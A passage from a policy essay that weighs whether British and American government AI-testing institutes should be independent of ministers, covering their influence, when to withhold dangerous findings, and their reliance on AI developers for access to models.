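If all four premises are true, ministers should not have that control. The second is the easiest to support, because Lutnick's department tests American models while trying to promote them, and Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic on the day he renamed the institute that tests its models. The third has support in the United States, where officials removed a director and restricted publication in 2026. Kyle's letter shows that a British minister can tell UK AISI what to test, but there is no known case of a minister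 blocking a finding.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the kind of test. Another laboratory can check a score on a public benchmark, but not a result from a private hijacking test. The first premise also has limits, because some of the institutes' work is confidential advice to governments, and an official who doubts that advice can question the staff directly.

Opponents of independence reply that research is useful only if decision-makers listen to it. Transformer argues that UK AISI has more influence than its American counterpart partly because of its close links to government. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. CAISI, by contrast, seems to have had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's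 models, even though Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what one of them could do. UK AISI also has several times as much money and staff, so its links to government may not explain all of the difference, but an institute that never meets ministers would find it harder to influence them.

This reply justifies giving researchers access to ministers, but not giving ministers control over what researchers publish. AP compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles, analyses the results and shares the data with the public. The agency's work also informs national standards. An AI institute could work similarly, with ministers choosing broad priorities and staff choosing the methods and publishing the results.

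The main difficulty is that AI findings can be more dangerous to publish than crash-test results. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, so someone must have the power to withhold it. UK AISI already withholds the details of high-risk tests while publishing general conclusions, which shows that a government can protect dangerous information without stopping every assessment. A rule could require officials to give a security reason for each finding they withhold and to review the decision after a fixed time.

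An institute independent of ministers would still depend on AI companies, because it can't test an unreleased closed model unless the developer provides it. Independence might even weaken its position with the companies, because American developers cooperate partly under government pressure. Khlaaf's demand for separation from industry is therefore harder to meet than the demand for separation from politicians, since an institute can publish without a minister's approval.

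Congress could protect the American centre's publications by passing a law that gives the centre a right to publish and its director a fixed term. A law that only established the centre would not stop the White House from dismissing the director or halting the centre's reports.
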